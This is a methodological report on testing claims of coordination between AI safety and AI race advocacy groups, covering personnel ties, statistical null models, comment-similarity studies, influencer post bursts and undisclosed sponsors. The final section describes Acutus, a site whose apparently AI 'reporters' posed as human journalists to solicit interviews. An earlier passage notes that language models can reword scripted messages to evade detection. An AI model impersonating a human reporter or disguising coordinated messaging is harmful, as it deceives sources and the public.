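By 2023 the ties to Anthropic were even closer. Karnofsky had married Daniela Amodei, by then Anthropic's president. Luke Muehlhauser, who ran Open Philanthropy's grants on AI policy, sat on Anthropic's four-member board. Jason Matheny, RAND's chief executive, had just joined the five-member Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic created to choose some of its directors. Open Philanthropy said that Muehlhauser had no financial interest in Anthropic, and RAND described Matheny as "financially disinterested". Matheny left the trust that December, Muehlhauser left the board in 2024, and Karnofsky joined Anthropic's staff in 2025, so a chart that still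 showed their 2023 posts would be wrong about all three.

These ties are strong evidence that a major safety funder and Anthropic's founders could talk privately whenever they liked. They don't show that either gave the other orders, and most of the ties are within the safety camp.

The OpenAI board seat connected a safety funder to a company whose president later financed race advocacy. Karnofsky left the board in 2021, four years before Leading the Future existed, so he could not have used the seat to direct it. Open Philanthropy's main funder, Dustin Moskovitz, also had a business tie to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who led a $50 million investment in Moskovitz's software company, Asana, in 2016. A critic could connect Altman to Amodei through Moskovitz, but none of the three has authority over both OpenAI and Anthropic.

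### Who set up Leading the Future

Leading the Future and Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, have overlapping staff. *OpenAI’s president and Andreessen Horowitz are helping lead a $100 million Silicon Valley push* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reports that Vlasto was also Fairshake's spokesman and media strategist. Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #62* lists both Vlasto and Moffatt in senior roles at Fairshake, but its publisher is a safety group, and Moffatt's role is less well documented than Vlasto's. Moffatt is chief executive of Targeted Victory, a conservative consulting firm that has worked for the Republican National Committee.

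Andreessen Horowitz was among Fairshake's largest donors, and Leading the Future hoped to repeat Fairshake's success. An investor who liked the first campaign had reason to hire some of the same people for the second. This overlap helps explain the two groups' similar tactics, but it isn't evidence for or against ties to safety groups.

OpenAI's role is more disputed. *The “guerilla warrior” who taught OpenAI to fight* (Lapowsky) reports that OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, previously set up Fairshake. He also sits on the board of Coinbase, a major Fairshake donor. *Obsolete*, a newsletter critical of OpenAI, quotes a *Wall Street Journal* report that Lehane, Greg Brockman and an Andreessen Horowitz executive took part in early talks about promoting industry-friendly policies. It also quotes *WIRED*'s report that Lehane "helped set up" Leading the Future. Lehane told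 *WIRED* that he was no longer involved and had given the group no feedback since its launch.

Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future* also reports a rumour among AI policy specialists that Lehane chose Vlasto to help lead the group. Neither OpenAI nor Leading the Future denied it when asked, which is weak evidence. Text messages from Nathan Leamer, who heads Build American AI, are better evidence. He wrote in May 2026 that OpenAI was one of four entities funding his project, and later that "the corporate funders all have a say" through Moffatt and Vlasto.

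OpenAI's staff had been putting pressure on the company, and questioned Lehane about the group at a tense meeting in May. OpenAI's *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026), published on 1 June, stated that the Brockmans had acted in a personal capacity, and that OpenAI neither directed Leading the Future nor had "visibility into their operations". *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) reported that the company's chief strategy officer had given employees a preview of the post. After Leamer's messages emerged, OpenAI told Transformer that Lehane had been consulted at the start but had no current role. Leading the Future said that it had never received money from OpenAI and that Moffatt and Vlasto alone made its decisions.

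Leamer may have been using "OpenAI" as shorthand for Brockman. Federal filings list the Brockmans, but not OpenAI, as donors to Leading the Future, which gave money to Build American AI. That would explain Leamer's comment about funding and make OpenAI's denial technically true. It would not explain his remark that the funders have a say, which contradicts Leading the Future's account. Messages between the funders and Vlasto or Moffatt could show which account is right.

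Both groups changed their positions that spring. Transformer reports that Build American AI endorsed an Illinois AI safety bill shortly after OpenAI did, and that Leading the Future endorsed New York's RAISE Act, which it had campaigned against. (With that change, Anthropic and Leading the Future agree on one of the two proposals on which both have taken positions, up from none.) Another group backed by Andreessen Horowitz had opposed both measures. Leading the Future's network moved away from its largest donor's position and towards OpenAI's, which is modest evidence of OpenAI's influence. But the Illinois bill had already passed, and Build American AI gave up little by endorsing it.

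Brockman connects OpenAI to Leading the Future. Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026) reports that he signed President Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement for OpenAI while Leading the Future, to which he had donated, backed candidates who opposed restrictions. He may believe in light federal rules and see no conflict. Critics say he wants credit for safety while paying to prevent binding laws. Both explanations fit his two roles, and neither requires a pact with safety groups.

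### People who moved between the camps

Leopold Aschenbrenner is the best-known person to move from safety work towards race arguments. He worked for the FTX Future Fund, a philanthropy with close ties to effective altruism, and then on an OpenAI team that studied how to control AI smarter than people. OpenAI dismissed him in April 2024. Two months later he published *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays arguing that superintelligence might arrive within a few years and that the United States had to stay ahead of China. He then started an investment fund focused on AI.

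An affiliation network would show him as a bridge between the camps, but his essays explain how he came to that position. He still thought superintelligence was dangerous, and he wanted a lead large enough to leave time for safety work. He also wanted a government-led project with strict security, which is hard to describe as lighter regulation. He now has money at stake in fast AI development, but he published the argument before he started the fund.

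Dean Ball moved partly in the other direction. He helped write the Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan, subtitled "Winning the Race", and later joined OpenAI. In July 2026 he signed the employees' letter on preparing for a slowdown. Jacob Coxon worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic before he resigned with his warning in September. He criticised companies he had close ties to through his career, so a person's past employer is a poor guide to their present loyalties.

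When someone moves from one side to the other, an investigator can compare what they wrote before and after the move, and check whether their views changed before they took the new job. A planted agent would need continuing contact with the old side. Without evidence of that contact, a change of mind is the simpler explanation.

### How much overlap to expect by chance

Suppose a researcher finds 22 people with ties to both camps. A null model can show whether that is unusual. Take an invented field of $N$ = 2,000 policy professionals, of whom $a$ = 150 have ties to safety groups and $b$ = 200 to race groups. If the two kinds of tie are unrelated, the expected number with both is:

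$$E = \frac{ab}{N} = \frac{150 \times 200}{2000} = 15$$

Chance would usually produce a number somewhat above or below 15. The standard deviation, which measures the typical size of that variation, is:

$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{ab}{N}\left(1-\frac{b}{N}\right)\frac{N-a}{N-1}} \approx 3.5$$

The researcher's count of 22 is about two standard deviations above 15. Chance alone would produce a count of 22 or more only about 4 percent of the time, so the overlap looks suspicious.

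Now suppose that only 1,000 of these professionals could realistically have worked on AI policy, including everyone with a tie to either camp. The expected overlap doubles to 30, so the actual overlap of 22 now looks like evidence that the camps avoid each other.

| People in the pool | Expected in both camps | Standard deviation | 22 people looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 15 | 3.5 | High |
| 1,364 | 22 | 4.1 | Normal |
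| 1,000 | 30 | 4.5 | Low |

The result therefore depends on the choice of pool. A critic can make almost any overlap look suspicious by including thousands of lobbyists who would never work on AI. The best protection is to define the pool before counting, perhaps as everyone who testified or lobbied on AI in a given period, and to publish results for several reasonable pools.

The calculation also assumes that everyone in the pool is equally likely to have each kind of tie. Suppose half of the 2,000 are AI specialists, and they include 120 of the 150 people with safety ties and 150 of the 200 with race ties. Calculating each half separately gives:

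$$\frac{120 \times 150}{1000} + \frac{30 \times 50}{1000} = 19.5$$

Compared with this figure, 22 is not unusual. A small field will produce many shared ties without any plan, because both camps want to hire the same few specialists.

With real data, a computer can shuffle the jobs thousands of times while keeping each person's number of jobs and each organisation's size the same. The researcher then compares the real overlap with the overlap in the shuffled versions. Shuffling only among people in the same city, profession and period makes the comparison fairer, because a Washington lobbyist was unlikely to get a research job in San Francisco.

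Searching many pairs of organisations will also turn up some that look suspicious by chance. Forty organisations form 780 pairs, and if each pair has a 5 percent chance of looking suspicious by accident, about 39 will. A critic who publishes only those 39 will seem to have found a conspiracy.

Even an overlap that remains after these checks may reflect a factor the pool left out, such as a large former employer. The next step is to examine what the people in the overlap did, starting with anyone who held senior posts in both camps at the same time. Vlasto, Moffatt, Lehane, Karnofsky and Matheny have all held several influential posts, but none is known to have held one in each election network.

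## Testing whether texts and timing move together

A shared funder or employee gives two groups a chance to coordinate, and their writing may show whether they did. If a grant changes what a group argues, its documents should become more like the funder's after the money arrives. If someone hands out a script, the same phrases should appear in several places within hours. Researchers can test for both patterns, but they have to allow for ordinary reasons people write similar things at about the same time.

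### Grants and comments on regulation

The strongest published test of whether grants affect what groups argue is about American regulation in general, not AI. Federal agencies normally have to publish a proposed rule, accept public comments and consider them before finalizing it. *Hall of Mirrors* (Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues, 2021) tested whether nonprofits' comments were related to the charitable grants they received from companies. An official who doesn't know that a company funds a charity may mistake the charity's agreement with the company for independent support.

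The researchers collected comments that agencies had posted on regulations.gov from 2003 to 2016, and picked out about 981,000 that organisations had written. Of the 1,397 large companies they searched for, 892 had commented at least once. Many large companies have charitable foundations, which must list their grants above $5,000 on their tax returns. The researchers used these returns to find 11,002 nonprofits that had received a grant from one of the foundations and had commented on a rule. They could not include gifts that companies or their executives made directly, which are much harder to trace.

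A simple comparison of funded and unfunded nonprofits would be misleading. A drug company's foundation tends to fund health charities, and both will comment on health rules whether or not the grants influence anyone. So the researchers compared each pair of company and nonprofit with itself in other years. Slightly simplified, their main equation was:

$$C_{fgt} = \beta D_{fgt} + \delta_{fg} + \delta_t + \varepsilon_{fgt}$$

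Here $C_{fgt}$ is 1 if company $f$ and nonprofit $g$ both commented on the same rule in year $t$, and 0 otherwise. $D_{fgt}$ is 1 if the company gave the nonprofit a grant in that year or the year before, and 0 otherwise. $\delta_{fg}$ accounts for how often the pair usually comment together, $\delta_t$ accounts for years in which everyone commented more, and $\varepsilon_{fgt}$ is the unexplained remainder. $\beta$ measures how much more often a pair commented together in the year of a grant or the year after than in other years.

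On average, 0.175 percent of the pairs commented on the same rule in a given year. A recent grant was associated with an increase of 0.133 percentage points, or 76 percent, though the absolute change is small, from about 18 pairs in 10,000 to about 31. When the researchers also controlled for how active each company and each nonprofit was that year, the increase fell to 46 percent.

The timing also fits the idea that grants encourage comments. Grants made the year before a joint comment predicted it much better than grants made the same year. In the strictest version of the test, grants made the year after did not predict it.

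When the researchers allowed only for the year, the gap between pairs with and without a recent grant was 1.167 percentage points, almost nine times the estimate from comparisons within pairs. Most of that larger gap came from companies funding nonprofits that already worked on the same subjects. Simply counting how often an AI safety group and its funder, or a think tank and its corporate donor, comment on the same bill could exaggerate the influence of the money just as badly.

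### Measuring how alike two texts are

The researchers also wanted to know whether grants brought the content of the comments closer together. Counting shared words is a poor measure, because every comment on AI will contain "AI" and "the". The usual solution is to give rare words more weight. In its common form, the weight of word $i$ in document $d$ is:

$$w_{id} = n_{id} \ln\frac{N}{N_i}$$

where $n_{id}$ is the number of times the word appears in the document, $N$ is the number of documents, and $N_i$ is the number of documents that contain the word. A word that appears in every document gets a weight of zero. The similarity of documents $a$ and $b$ is then the cosine of the angle between their lists of weights:

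$$\text{sim}(a,b) = \frac{\sum_i w_{ia}\, w_{ib}}{\sqrt{\sum_i w_{ia}^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_i w_{ib}^2}}$$

It is 0 if the documents share no weighted words, and 1 if they use the same words in the same proportions.

For example, suppose that of 10,000 comments, 1,000 mention "preemption", 1,000 mention "copyright", and only 10 mention "chip metering". Comment A mentions preemption and chip metering, comment B mentions preemption and copyright, and comment C mentions chip metering and copyright, once each. If we ignore all other words, A shares one term with each of the other two comments, but its similarity is 0.22 to B and 0.90 to C because so few comments mention chip metering.

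Bertrand and colleagues added a step called latent semantic analysis, which treats words that often appear together as related, so two comments can count as similar without using the same words. They applied it to companies and nonprofits that had commented on the same rule, such as Bank of America and the Greenlining Institute, which promotes credit for poor and minority families. The bank gave the institute $150,000 in 2010, and the next year both warned that a proposed mortgage rule would keep people from getting loans. The researchers do not accuse either of deception, and the institute had its own reasons to want easier mortgages.

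After a company's recent grant to a nonprofit, their comments were 4.7 percent of a standard deviation more similar than those of other pairs commenting on the same rule. When the researchers compared the same pair with and without a recent grant, the difference was 6.1 percent. This tiny change would move an average pair from the 50th percentile of similarity to about the 52nd. It is also uncertain, since chance alone would produce a result that large about 8 percent of the time. The evidence that grants changed what nonprofits wrote is therefore much weaker than the evidence that grants were followed by more joint comments.

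Similar words can express opposite opinions, so the researchers also checked the tone of each comment by counting negative words. They found no sign that nonprofits were using their donors' vocabulary to argue against those donors, but also no sign that a nonprofit's comment and its donor's became closer in tone after a grant.

Finally, they looked at what agencies wrote when they published the finished rules. If one of a company's recent grantees had also commented, the agency's explanation was closer to the company's comment by 16 percent of a standard deviation. Among agencies that usually name commenters, the company's name also appeared 33 percent more often. The results barely changed when the researchers controlled for how much each company spent on lobbying the agency. But they compared the comments with the agencies' explanations, not with the rules themselves, so the evidence that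 agencies paid attention to the companies is stronger than the evidence that agencies changed the rules for them.

### Comments bought, or allies helped to speak

The results have two main interpretations. Nonprofits may change what they say in return for money, or companies may find nonprofits that already agree with them on a coming rule and pay for the staff and time needed to write a comment. Only the first would be coordination, because in the second the nonprofit has made no agreement with its funder.

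The comparison within pairs makes the second interpretation less likely, because a constant friendship between a company and a nonprofit can't explain the result. The researchers also found somewhat greater similarity after grants when they compared only companies, nonprofits and agencies of the same kinds. But a company could still wait to send a grant until a nonprofit happened to agree with it on one rule. The data can't exclude this, because nobody can observe what the nonprofit would have written without the money.

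Bertrand and colleagues therefore also describe cases in which documents or witnesses revealed more. The Florida branch of the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, filed comments copied word for word from the lobbying material of a power company that funded it. The branch's director later said it had to support the utilities' position if it wanted the money. In Missouri, a coal company stopped funding an NAACP branch that had criticised coal to regulators. These cases show that money does buy some comments, but not how many, because they became public through lawsuits and through journalists and campaigners looking for the worst examples.

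Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues became more careful over time about claiming that grants influence what nonprofits say. In the abstract of their 2018 working paper, *Hall of Mirrors*, they wrote that companies seemed to use grants to "induce" nonprofits to make favourable comments. Their 2021 article also considers the possibility that companies fund nonprofits they already like, and it calls the evidence circumstantial. They point out that even this can mislead officials, who hear more from those nonprofits and don't know why.

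### Running the test on AI policy

The public comments on the Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan are a good place to start. NITRD, a federal programme that coordinates computing research, published 10,068 of them after the comment period closed in March 2025. Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic and many nonprofits and universities sent comments. The Leading the Future and Public First networks did not exist yet, so the comments can provide evidence only about their backers.

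A researcher would first need a list of the grants each nonprofit had received in the preceding two or three years, with dates. Tax returns and Coefficient Giving's database would supply part of it, but many gifts would be missing. If a philanthropist funded several groups but sent no comment, the researcher could compare the groups' comments with one another.

The next step is to calculate the similarity of each pair of comments and compare several kinds of pair:

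- a funder and its grantee, against a similar funder and nonprofit with no grant between them
- the same funder and grantee before and after the grant
- pairs in which the grant came only after the comments, which should show no effect if the money caused the similarity
- a safety group and a race group that share a funder, against a safety group and a race group that do not

The second comparison needs comments from several consultations, and the Action Plan comments come from only one. The researcher would have to add others, such as the responses to the Commerce Department's earlier requests for comment on AI accountability and open-weight models. The equation would then be much like the one in *Hall of Mirrors*, with similarity as the outcome and consultations in place of years.

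It would be best to decide what each result means before running the test:

| Result | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| Funders and grantees are alike, but equally so before the grant | Funders choose groups that already agree with them |
| They become more alike after the grant, and later grants predict nothing | Influence, or well-timed support for an ally |
| Safety and race groups with a shared funder are no more alike than those without one | Evidence against coordination of their arguments by that funder |
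| No clear difference, but a large margin of error | Very little |

The last row is a serious possibility. Bertrand and colleagues compared 71,195 pairs of comments to estimate the change in similarity within pairs, and their standard error was still 3.5 percent of a standard deviation. If a study of AI policy had only 700 pairs, about a hundredth as many, its standard error would be roughly ten times as large, and it could miss an effect ten times the size of theirs. It might detect wholesale copying, but probably not a slight change in emphasis after a grant.

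The test would also miss groups that coordinate by pretending to disagree, because they would deliberately write different comments. Opponents often use the same vocabulary, so someone would still have to read the most similar pairs of comments and record each group's position.

Nobody appears to have published this test for AI policy. The closest study is probably *The People Have Spoken* (Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka, 2025), which examined what different kinds of organisation wanted, not who funded them. It used a language model to sort the Action Plan comments into six worldviews, including "Accelerationist", "Safety Advocate" and "National Security Hawk". IFP, a think tank, used AI to extract the recommendations from every comment and put them in a searchable database, which would save a researcher a good deal of work. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, compared the comments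 with the priorities in the finished plan.

The worldview labels would be a poor substitute for a similarity score. The two language models that Carvão and colleagues tried gave a comment the same worldview label only about 85 percent of the time. The researchers also instructed the model to assign "National Security Hawk" to comments that discussed export controls or a global AI race. They describe Anthropic as both a safety advocate and a hawk. If the labels linked Anthropic to the race camp, that link could therefore come partly from the instructions.

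### Finding synchronised posts

Social media investigators have far more texts and usually know the minute each one was posted. They often look for accounts that post nearly the same words within a short period. Software links two accounts each time this happens, discards links that occur only once or twice, and shows which accounts form clusters. A person then reads the posts in each cluster.

The investigator has to choose how close in time and how similar in wording the posts must be, and how often two accounts must match. No choice works for every case, because automated accounts may post within seconds of one another, while people working from the same talking points may spread their posts over a day.

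Timing alone produces many false matches. Suppose 1,000 people each post once about a bill, at random times during one week. They form 499,500 pairs, and about 99 of them will post within a minute of each other by chance. About 5,900 will post within an hour of each other. Requiring repeated matches removes most of these. If the same 1,000 people also post about two other bills, fewer than one pair should post within an hour of each other all three times.

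That calculation assumes that people choose their times independently, which they often don't. Two accounts may post similar text together because:

- both are reacting to the same news or repeating the same headline
- one copied the other's public post
- a campaign gave its supporters a message to share
- both asked a chatbot to write the post

Campaigners who post a shared message are coordinating, but often in an open and ordinary way. If a safety group or a race group asks its members to post a suggested sentence on the day of a vote, software that looks for matching posts will flag hundreds of sincere volunteers. An investigator who calls one side's posts grassroots and the other's astroturfing needs evidence from outside the posts, such as payments or instructions to hide the source.

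The method also misses coordinated messages that have been reworded. Anyone who wants to avoid detection can ask a language model for 50 versions of one message. A strict wording threshold will then find nothing, and a looser one will flag people who simply share an opinion.

### How surprising are 12 posts in a day?

Suppose a group of influencers normally publishes 3 posts a day about AI bills, and one day it publishes 12. If posts arrive independently at a steady average rate $\lambda$, the chance of exactly $k$ posts in a day follows the Poisson distribution:

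$$P(k) = \frac{e^{-\lambda}\lambda^k}{k!}$$

With $\lambda = 3$, the chance of 12 or more posts is about 7 in 100,000. That looks like strong evidence that something unusual happened, but its strength depends on whether 3 is the right expected number.

| Posts expected that day | Chance of 12 or more |
|---|---|
| 3 | About 0.007 percent |
| 8 | About 11 percent |
| 30 | More than 99.9 percent |

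If a big news story raises the expected number of posts to 30, then 12 is unremarkable. Even a modest story that raised it to 8 would make 12 fairly ordinary. The investigator therefore needs to estimate how much the news alone would have increased posting, perhaps by counting posts from similar accounts that nobody suspects.

Searching widely produces false alarms here too. Someone who watches 100 bills every day for a year, with 3 posts a day expected on each, will see two or three bursts of 12 or more posts in a day by chance. Large bursts are also more common than the Poisson distribution predicts, because influencers read one another and one post often prompts several more.

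An improbable burst of posts is also evidence only of a common cause. That cause might be a paid campaign, or it might be a speech, a vote or a popular post that the investigator overlooked.

### The posts against the AI OVERWATCH Act

In January 2026 a group of conservative influencers suddenly began posting attacks on the AI OVERWATCH Act, the Republican bill that would let Congress block sales of advanced AI chips to China. Model Republic's *Right-wing pundits suddenly hate an AI bill* appeared two days after the posts began. The Midas Project, Johnston's watchdog group, publishes Model Republic. The group said it took no position on the bill, but it has an interest in exposing AI companies.

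The article reproduces 13 posts from 12 accounts. Eleven appeared on Thursday 15 January, starting at 10:49 a.m., and the last came about 27 hours after the first. Seven of the accounts claimed, in these or similar words, that the bill would "strip" Trump of power, four called him commander in chief, and three mentioned Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader in the House. Two used the exact phrase "Democrats and their Deep State partners". Two misspelled "AI" with a lowercase L instead of a capital I, a mistake that is easy to copy but hard to make by typing.

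Several posts also blamed Democrats for the bill, and one said a long list of them had sponsored it. Model Republic found that every sponsor at the time was a Republican. That mistake could have come from a shared script, but these influencers might have blamed Democrats for any bill they disliked.

The exact matches are less conclusive than they look, because one account, "Not Jerome Powell", was involved in both. It shared the misspelling with Joey Mannarino and the phrase about the Deep State with Ryan Fournier. Both men had posted earlier that afternoon, so the account could have copied their public posts. That would not explain how the misspelling got into Mannarino's own post, and he may well have pasted it from somewhere else.

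The burst of posts also had a public trigger. On 14 January the administration formally approved sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China, a policy the bill threatened. That gave Trump's supporters a reason to discuss chips that week, but it doesn't explain why so many of them made the same arguments about a little-known bill. Nobody has published a count of similar influencers who ignored the bill, supported it or criticised it in other words. Without that count, it's impossible to calculate how improbable the 13 posts were, especially since Model Republic selected them for their similarity.

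At least some of the posts probably drew on common talking points. Their wording and timing barely help to determine whether anyone paid for them, because unpaid allies with a shared list of arguments would produce much the same posts as paid ones.

Model Republic based its case that the accounts were paid on their past behaviour. Several had promoted films or defended politicians in campaigns that it linked to a company, Influenceable. The Texas Tribune (2023) had reported that this company recruited young conservatives to promote films and political causes without disclosing the business relationship. Two of the accounts had disclosed paid partnerships when they promoted one of the films, and the company of another influencer, Brad Parscale, was an Influenceable partner. Some of the other links are weak. For example, *Sound of Freedom* was popular with conservatives, so promoting it is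 not a sign that someone was paid.

Model Republic said it did not know whether Influenceable or anyone else had organised the posts. It named Nvidia as the most obvious beneficiary, because the company stood to lose billions of dollars in sales and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had publicly opposed the bill. Nvidia therefore had a motive, but so did other opponents of the bill.

Representative Brian Mast, the bill's sponsor, was less careful. He accused Huang of using "paid minions" and said the influencers had copied Nvidia's talking points. Mast wanted to save his bill, and he offered no proof of payment. The Daily Caller News Foundation, a conservative news service, reported his accusation but noted that there was no direct evidence of a paid campaign. Techdirt's *Right Wing Influencers Caught Copy Pasting Identical Rants Against New AI Regulations* also overstated the evidence in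 its headline, because the posts shared phrases and arguments but were not identical.

On Friday night, Model Republic contacted Nvidia, Influenceable and the nine account holders it could reach. None had replied when the article appeared on Saturday, but they had so little time that their silence means almost nothing. Nvidia did not answer the Daily Caller News Foundation either. An Nvidia spokesman told Axios (2026) that the administration's critics were unintentionally helping foreign competitors, but he was defending chip sales, not responding to the claim about paid posts.

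Laura Loomer, the best-known of the influencers, told her followers to "kill the bill". In The Bulwark's *Is Laura Loomer for Sale?*, she denied taking money for posts. Reports sometimes mention this denial, but it was about an earlier, unrelated controversy. David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, reposted one of the attacks with the word "Correct". His repost shows that the administration liked the message, and it may have helped the message spread, but it came on Thursday night, after most of the influencers had written their posts.

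The next month, Johnston's *Another AI bill, another suspiciously coordinated influencer campaign* described seven similar posts from five accounts opposing a Florida bill on data centres. The posts made the same points in different words, as rewritten copies of one message would. Fournier took part in both bursts. Johnston also reported that Gentry Gevers, who had posted against the AI OVERWATCH Act, had worked as a recruiter for Influenceable. This makes a paid campaign more likely, though Johnston wrote that it was "still not a smoking gun".

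Both bursts lasted 27 hours, which Johnston found striking, but this is weak evidence of coordination because he chose which posts to include and therefore when each burst began and ended. Fournier's return is more informative. But someone who posts about politics every day will join many campaigns, so an investigator should check how many other bills Fournier attacked that winter.

If someone paid for the January posts, the payment would connect influencers to a company or its allies, not the race camp to the safety camp. The posts attacked a bill that Anthropic supported, and Loomer listed Amodei among the bill's backers. The posts also divided race advocates, since Mast and the influencers each claimed to be the ones protecting America's lead over China.

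### The same argument against opponents of AI

Critics of AI's opponents have also treated similar messages as a sign that someone is secretly directing those opponents. In July 2026, Rep. Gooden's office (2026) published a letter to the Justice Department about possible foreign influence on the American AI debate. It cites a Bitcoin Policy Institute report, which found that Chinese and Russian state media opposed new American AI infrastructure and export controls while their governments invested in AI at home. It also cites an OpenAI report on influence operations linked to China. OpenAI needs new data centres, so it benefits if people who oppose them appear to be working for a foreign government.

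Many Americans have their own reasons for wanting their country to build fewer data centres, which Chinese state media may well want too. In a November 2025 poll that Johnston cites, 41 percent supported a local ban on building them. By the simple formula for shared positions, agreeing with state media on something that common multiplies the odds that someone copied the position, rather than reached it independently, by at most $1/0.41$, or about 2.4.

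A false claim or odd phrase that appeared first in Chinese state media and then in a campaign group's leaflets would be better evidence of coordination. Investigators would also need to check which way the influence ran. If foreign accounts merely repeat what American campaigners already say, the campaigners may not know about it.

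## Finding undisclosed sponsors

Posts that share a phrase may come from one script, but an investigator can't tell from the phrase who paid for the script. To find the sponsor, the investigator has to trace the money back from the website, coalition or influencer that the public sees, through any firms in between. Reporters and campaigners have tried this on both camps in 2026. They found some real sponsors, but they also published funding chains that mix well-supported links with guesses.

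### Grading each link

It helps to write the chain out as a list of links, each between two named parties, and to grade every link separately:

| Grade | What supports the link |
|---|---|
| Documented | A record from someone in a position to know, such as a filing, contract or payment |
| Admitted | One of the parties, or someone working for them, confirms it |
| Inferred | Several facts fit the link and would be surprising without it |
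| Guessed | Only a motive, a resemblance or a suspicion |

Tax returns can document links between organizations. Before Nathan Leamer ran Build American AI, the nonprofit in Leading the Future's network, he was known as head of the Digital First Project. Transformer's *The tech non-profit sending most of its money to the consultancy* found that Digital First was not a separate legal entity. Leamer called it a project of American Resolve, a nonprofit set up in 2022 by a vice president of the Republican consulting firm Targeted Victory. Leamer was also a vice president there at the time. American Resolve's tax returns show that it paid Targeted Victory 75 percent of what it spent that year ($200,405 of $266,405) and 86 percent the next ($344,038 of $399,473). American Resolve's secretary, a former managing director of Targeted Victory, became president of Build American AI.

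The same case includes a much weaker link, between Meta and the advertisements Digital First ran against TikTok in early 2023. In 2022 the Washington Post reported that Meta had hired Targeted Victory to turn the public against TikTok. Meta may have paid for the Digital First advertisements, but this is only an inference because American Resolve does not disclose its donors.

Guesses about undisclosed sponsors often come from people with money at stake. Kevin O'Leary, an investor in a giant data centre planned for Utah, claimed that two local groups opposing it were working for the Chinese government. The groups deny it. WNYC's *The theory taking the rich by storm* reports that there is little evidence of a coordinated Chinese campaign against American data centres, and that many of the wealthy people promoting the theory have invested in AI.

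An investigator should also count original sources, since ten articles about the same investigation count as one source. They should read denials closely, because a group can deny one link while confirming another.

### The Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition

OpenAI and Common Sense Media, a child advocacy group, promoted rival California ballot measures on children and chatbots in 2025. In January 2026 they dropped both and announced a joint proposal, the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act, according to KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot* (January 9). The act would require companies to identify young users, protect them from emotional manipulation and targeted advertising, and submit to yearly safety audits. OpenAI's lobbyists had opposed a similar bill the year before. Chris Lehane of OpenAI told KQED that Common Sense Media was an attractive partner because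 voters, lawmakers and parents found it credible.

OpenAI's *Statement of Members* (2026), a California form, documents the company's link to the coalition that promoted the proposal. It gives the committee's registered name, which includes the words "sponsored by OpenAI". An OpenAI representative signed it on 22 January. The form exists to identify the owners of the OpenAI subsidiary involved, and it doesn't give the amount that OpenAI paid the coalition. The $61 billion on it appears beside the parent company's 99 percent stake in that subsidiary and is not a political donation.

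People the coalition asked for support say they did not know about OpenAI's role. Gizmodo's *Group Pushing Age Verification Requirements for AI*, which relays an investigation by the San Francisco Standard, reports that neither the coalition's emails to child safety groups nor its website mentioned OpenAI. Several groups and individuals lent their names without realising whom they were joining. One nonprofit leader, whom the Standard did not name, said the discovery left "a very grimy feeling" and called the emails "pretty misleading". The Standard described the coalition as entirely funded by OpenAI. OpenAI had not answered Gizmodo's request for comment when the article was published.

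The strongest points in OpenAI's favour are that it had publicly announced its support for the proposal and that the committee's registered name includes the company, so anyone who looked up the committee could have found its sponsor. But a charity director who receives an email about protecting children has little reason to search state filings, and the coalition didn't mention OpenAI when doing so might have changed the director's answer. Lehane's remark about credibility suggests why the company would benefit from that omission, though it doesn't prove that he or anyone else at OpenAI ordered it.

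The grades for this case therefore differ a good deal:

- OpenAI sponsored the coalition: documented.
- OpenAI supplied all of its money: reported by the Standard, but the form cannot confirm it. The Wall Street Journal had reported a pledge of $10 million to promote the act, which may have covered other work too.
- The outreach left OpenAI out: reported by recipients. Publishing the emails and old copies of the website would make it documented.
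- OpenAI backed the act to help another company that Sam Altman heads, which sells age verification: guessed. Gizmodo raises the possibility and offers only the motive.

OpenAI quietly paid for a campaign to regulate AI companies, which is close to the cooperative kind of bootleggers-and-Baptists coalition. The campaign involved child safety groups, and it is not evidence that OpenAI had an arrangement with people who want to slow AI down.

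### Acutus and its missing reporters

In April 2026 a "Michael Chen" emailed Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode. Chen said he was a reporter for The Wire by Acutus and asked for comment on an AI bill in Tennessee. He had already titled the article, his questions were framed aggressively, and he offered only a written interview. Calvin sent the email to Tyler Johnston, who could find no such reporter. Johnston concluded in *The reporters at this news site are AI bots* that Chen was software and that the site had probably never employed a human reporter.

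Johnston is not neutral. He leads the Midas Project, which campaigns against AI companies' conduct, and he has said that an anonymous account connected to the same political operation had begun attacking him personally. One reader who praised his article also asked the publication to say who funds it, a fair question for anyone who exposes other people's sponsors. His evidence about how the site worked is still strong, because much of it came from the site's own public files.

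He first ran all 94 articles through Pangram, a commercial program that estimates whether a text came from an AI. It classified 69 percent as fully AI-generated, 28 percent as partly AI-generated, and only three articles as human-written. False positives can't easily explain this result. Pangram flagged 91 articles. If people had written all 94, it would have flagged about one at a false positive rate of 1 percent, and about nine at a rate of 10 percent.

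The site's code is better evidence because it doesn't depend on a detector. It included parts of a private editing page, with a box for background information that the AI should use and a button labelled "Generate Story Draft". Other fields mentioned an "AI interviewer". The site also exposed its records of how each article was edited:

- A typical review took 44 seconds from the first correction to the last, and someone published the article about 10 seconds later.
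- On 42 of the 94 articles, the automated reviewer's final verdict was that the text needed revision. The site published them anyway.
- Some records kept the wording of an "original" AI draft next to a suggested change.

At least one real expert, Harvard Business School professor Joseph Fuller, took part. He wrote on LinkedIn that he had been happy to share his thoughts with Acutus, which he described as the work of independent journalists.

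Johnston had a harder time finding out who ran the site. Only four posts on X had linked to it, and Patrick Hynes, president of the Republican PR firm Novus Public Affairs, had written or reposted two of them. Hynes works in New Hampshire, which the site covered unusually often. An Acutus article quoted him praising the governor's housing policy, and Novus listed the state's home builders' association as a client. Another article attacked pharmacy middlemen ten days before President Trump signed a law restricting them. That article's private source log mentioned statements from the drug industry's trade group, also a Novus client, but the published text quoted nobody from the group.

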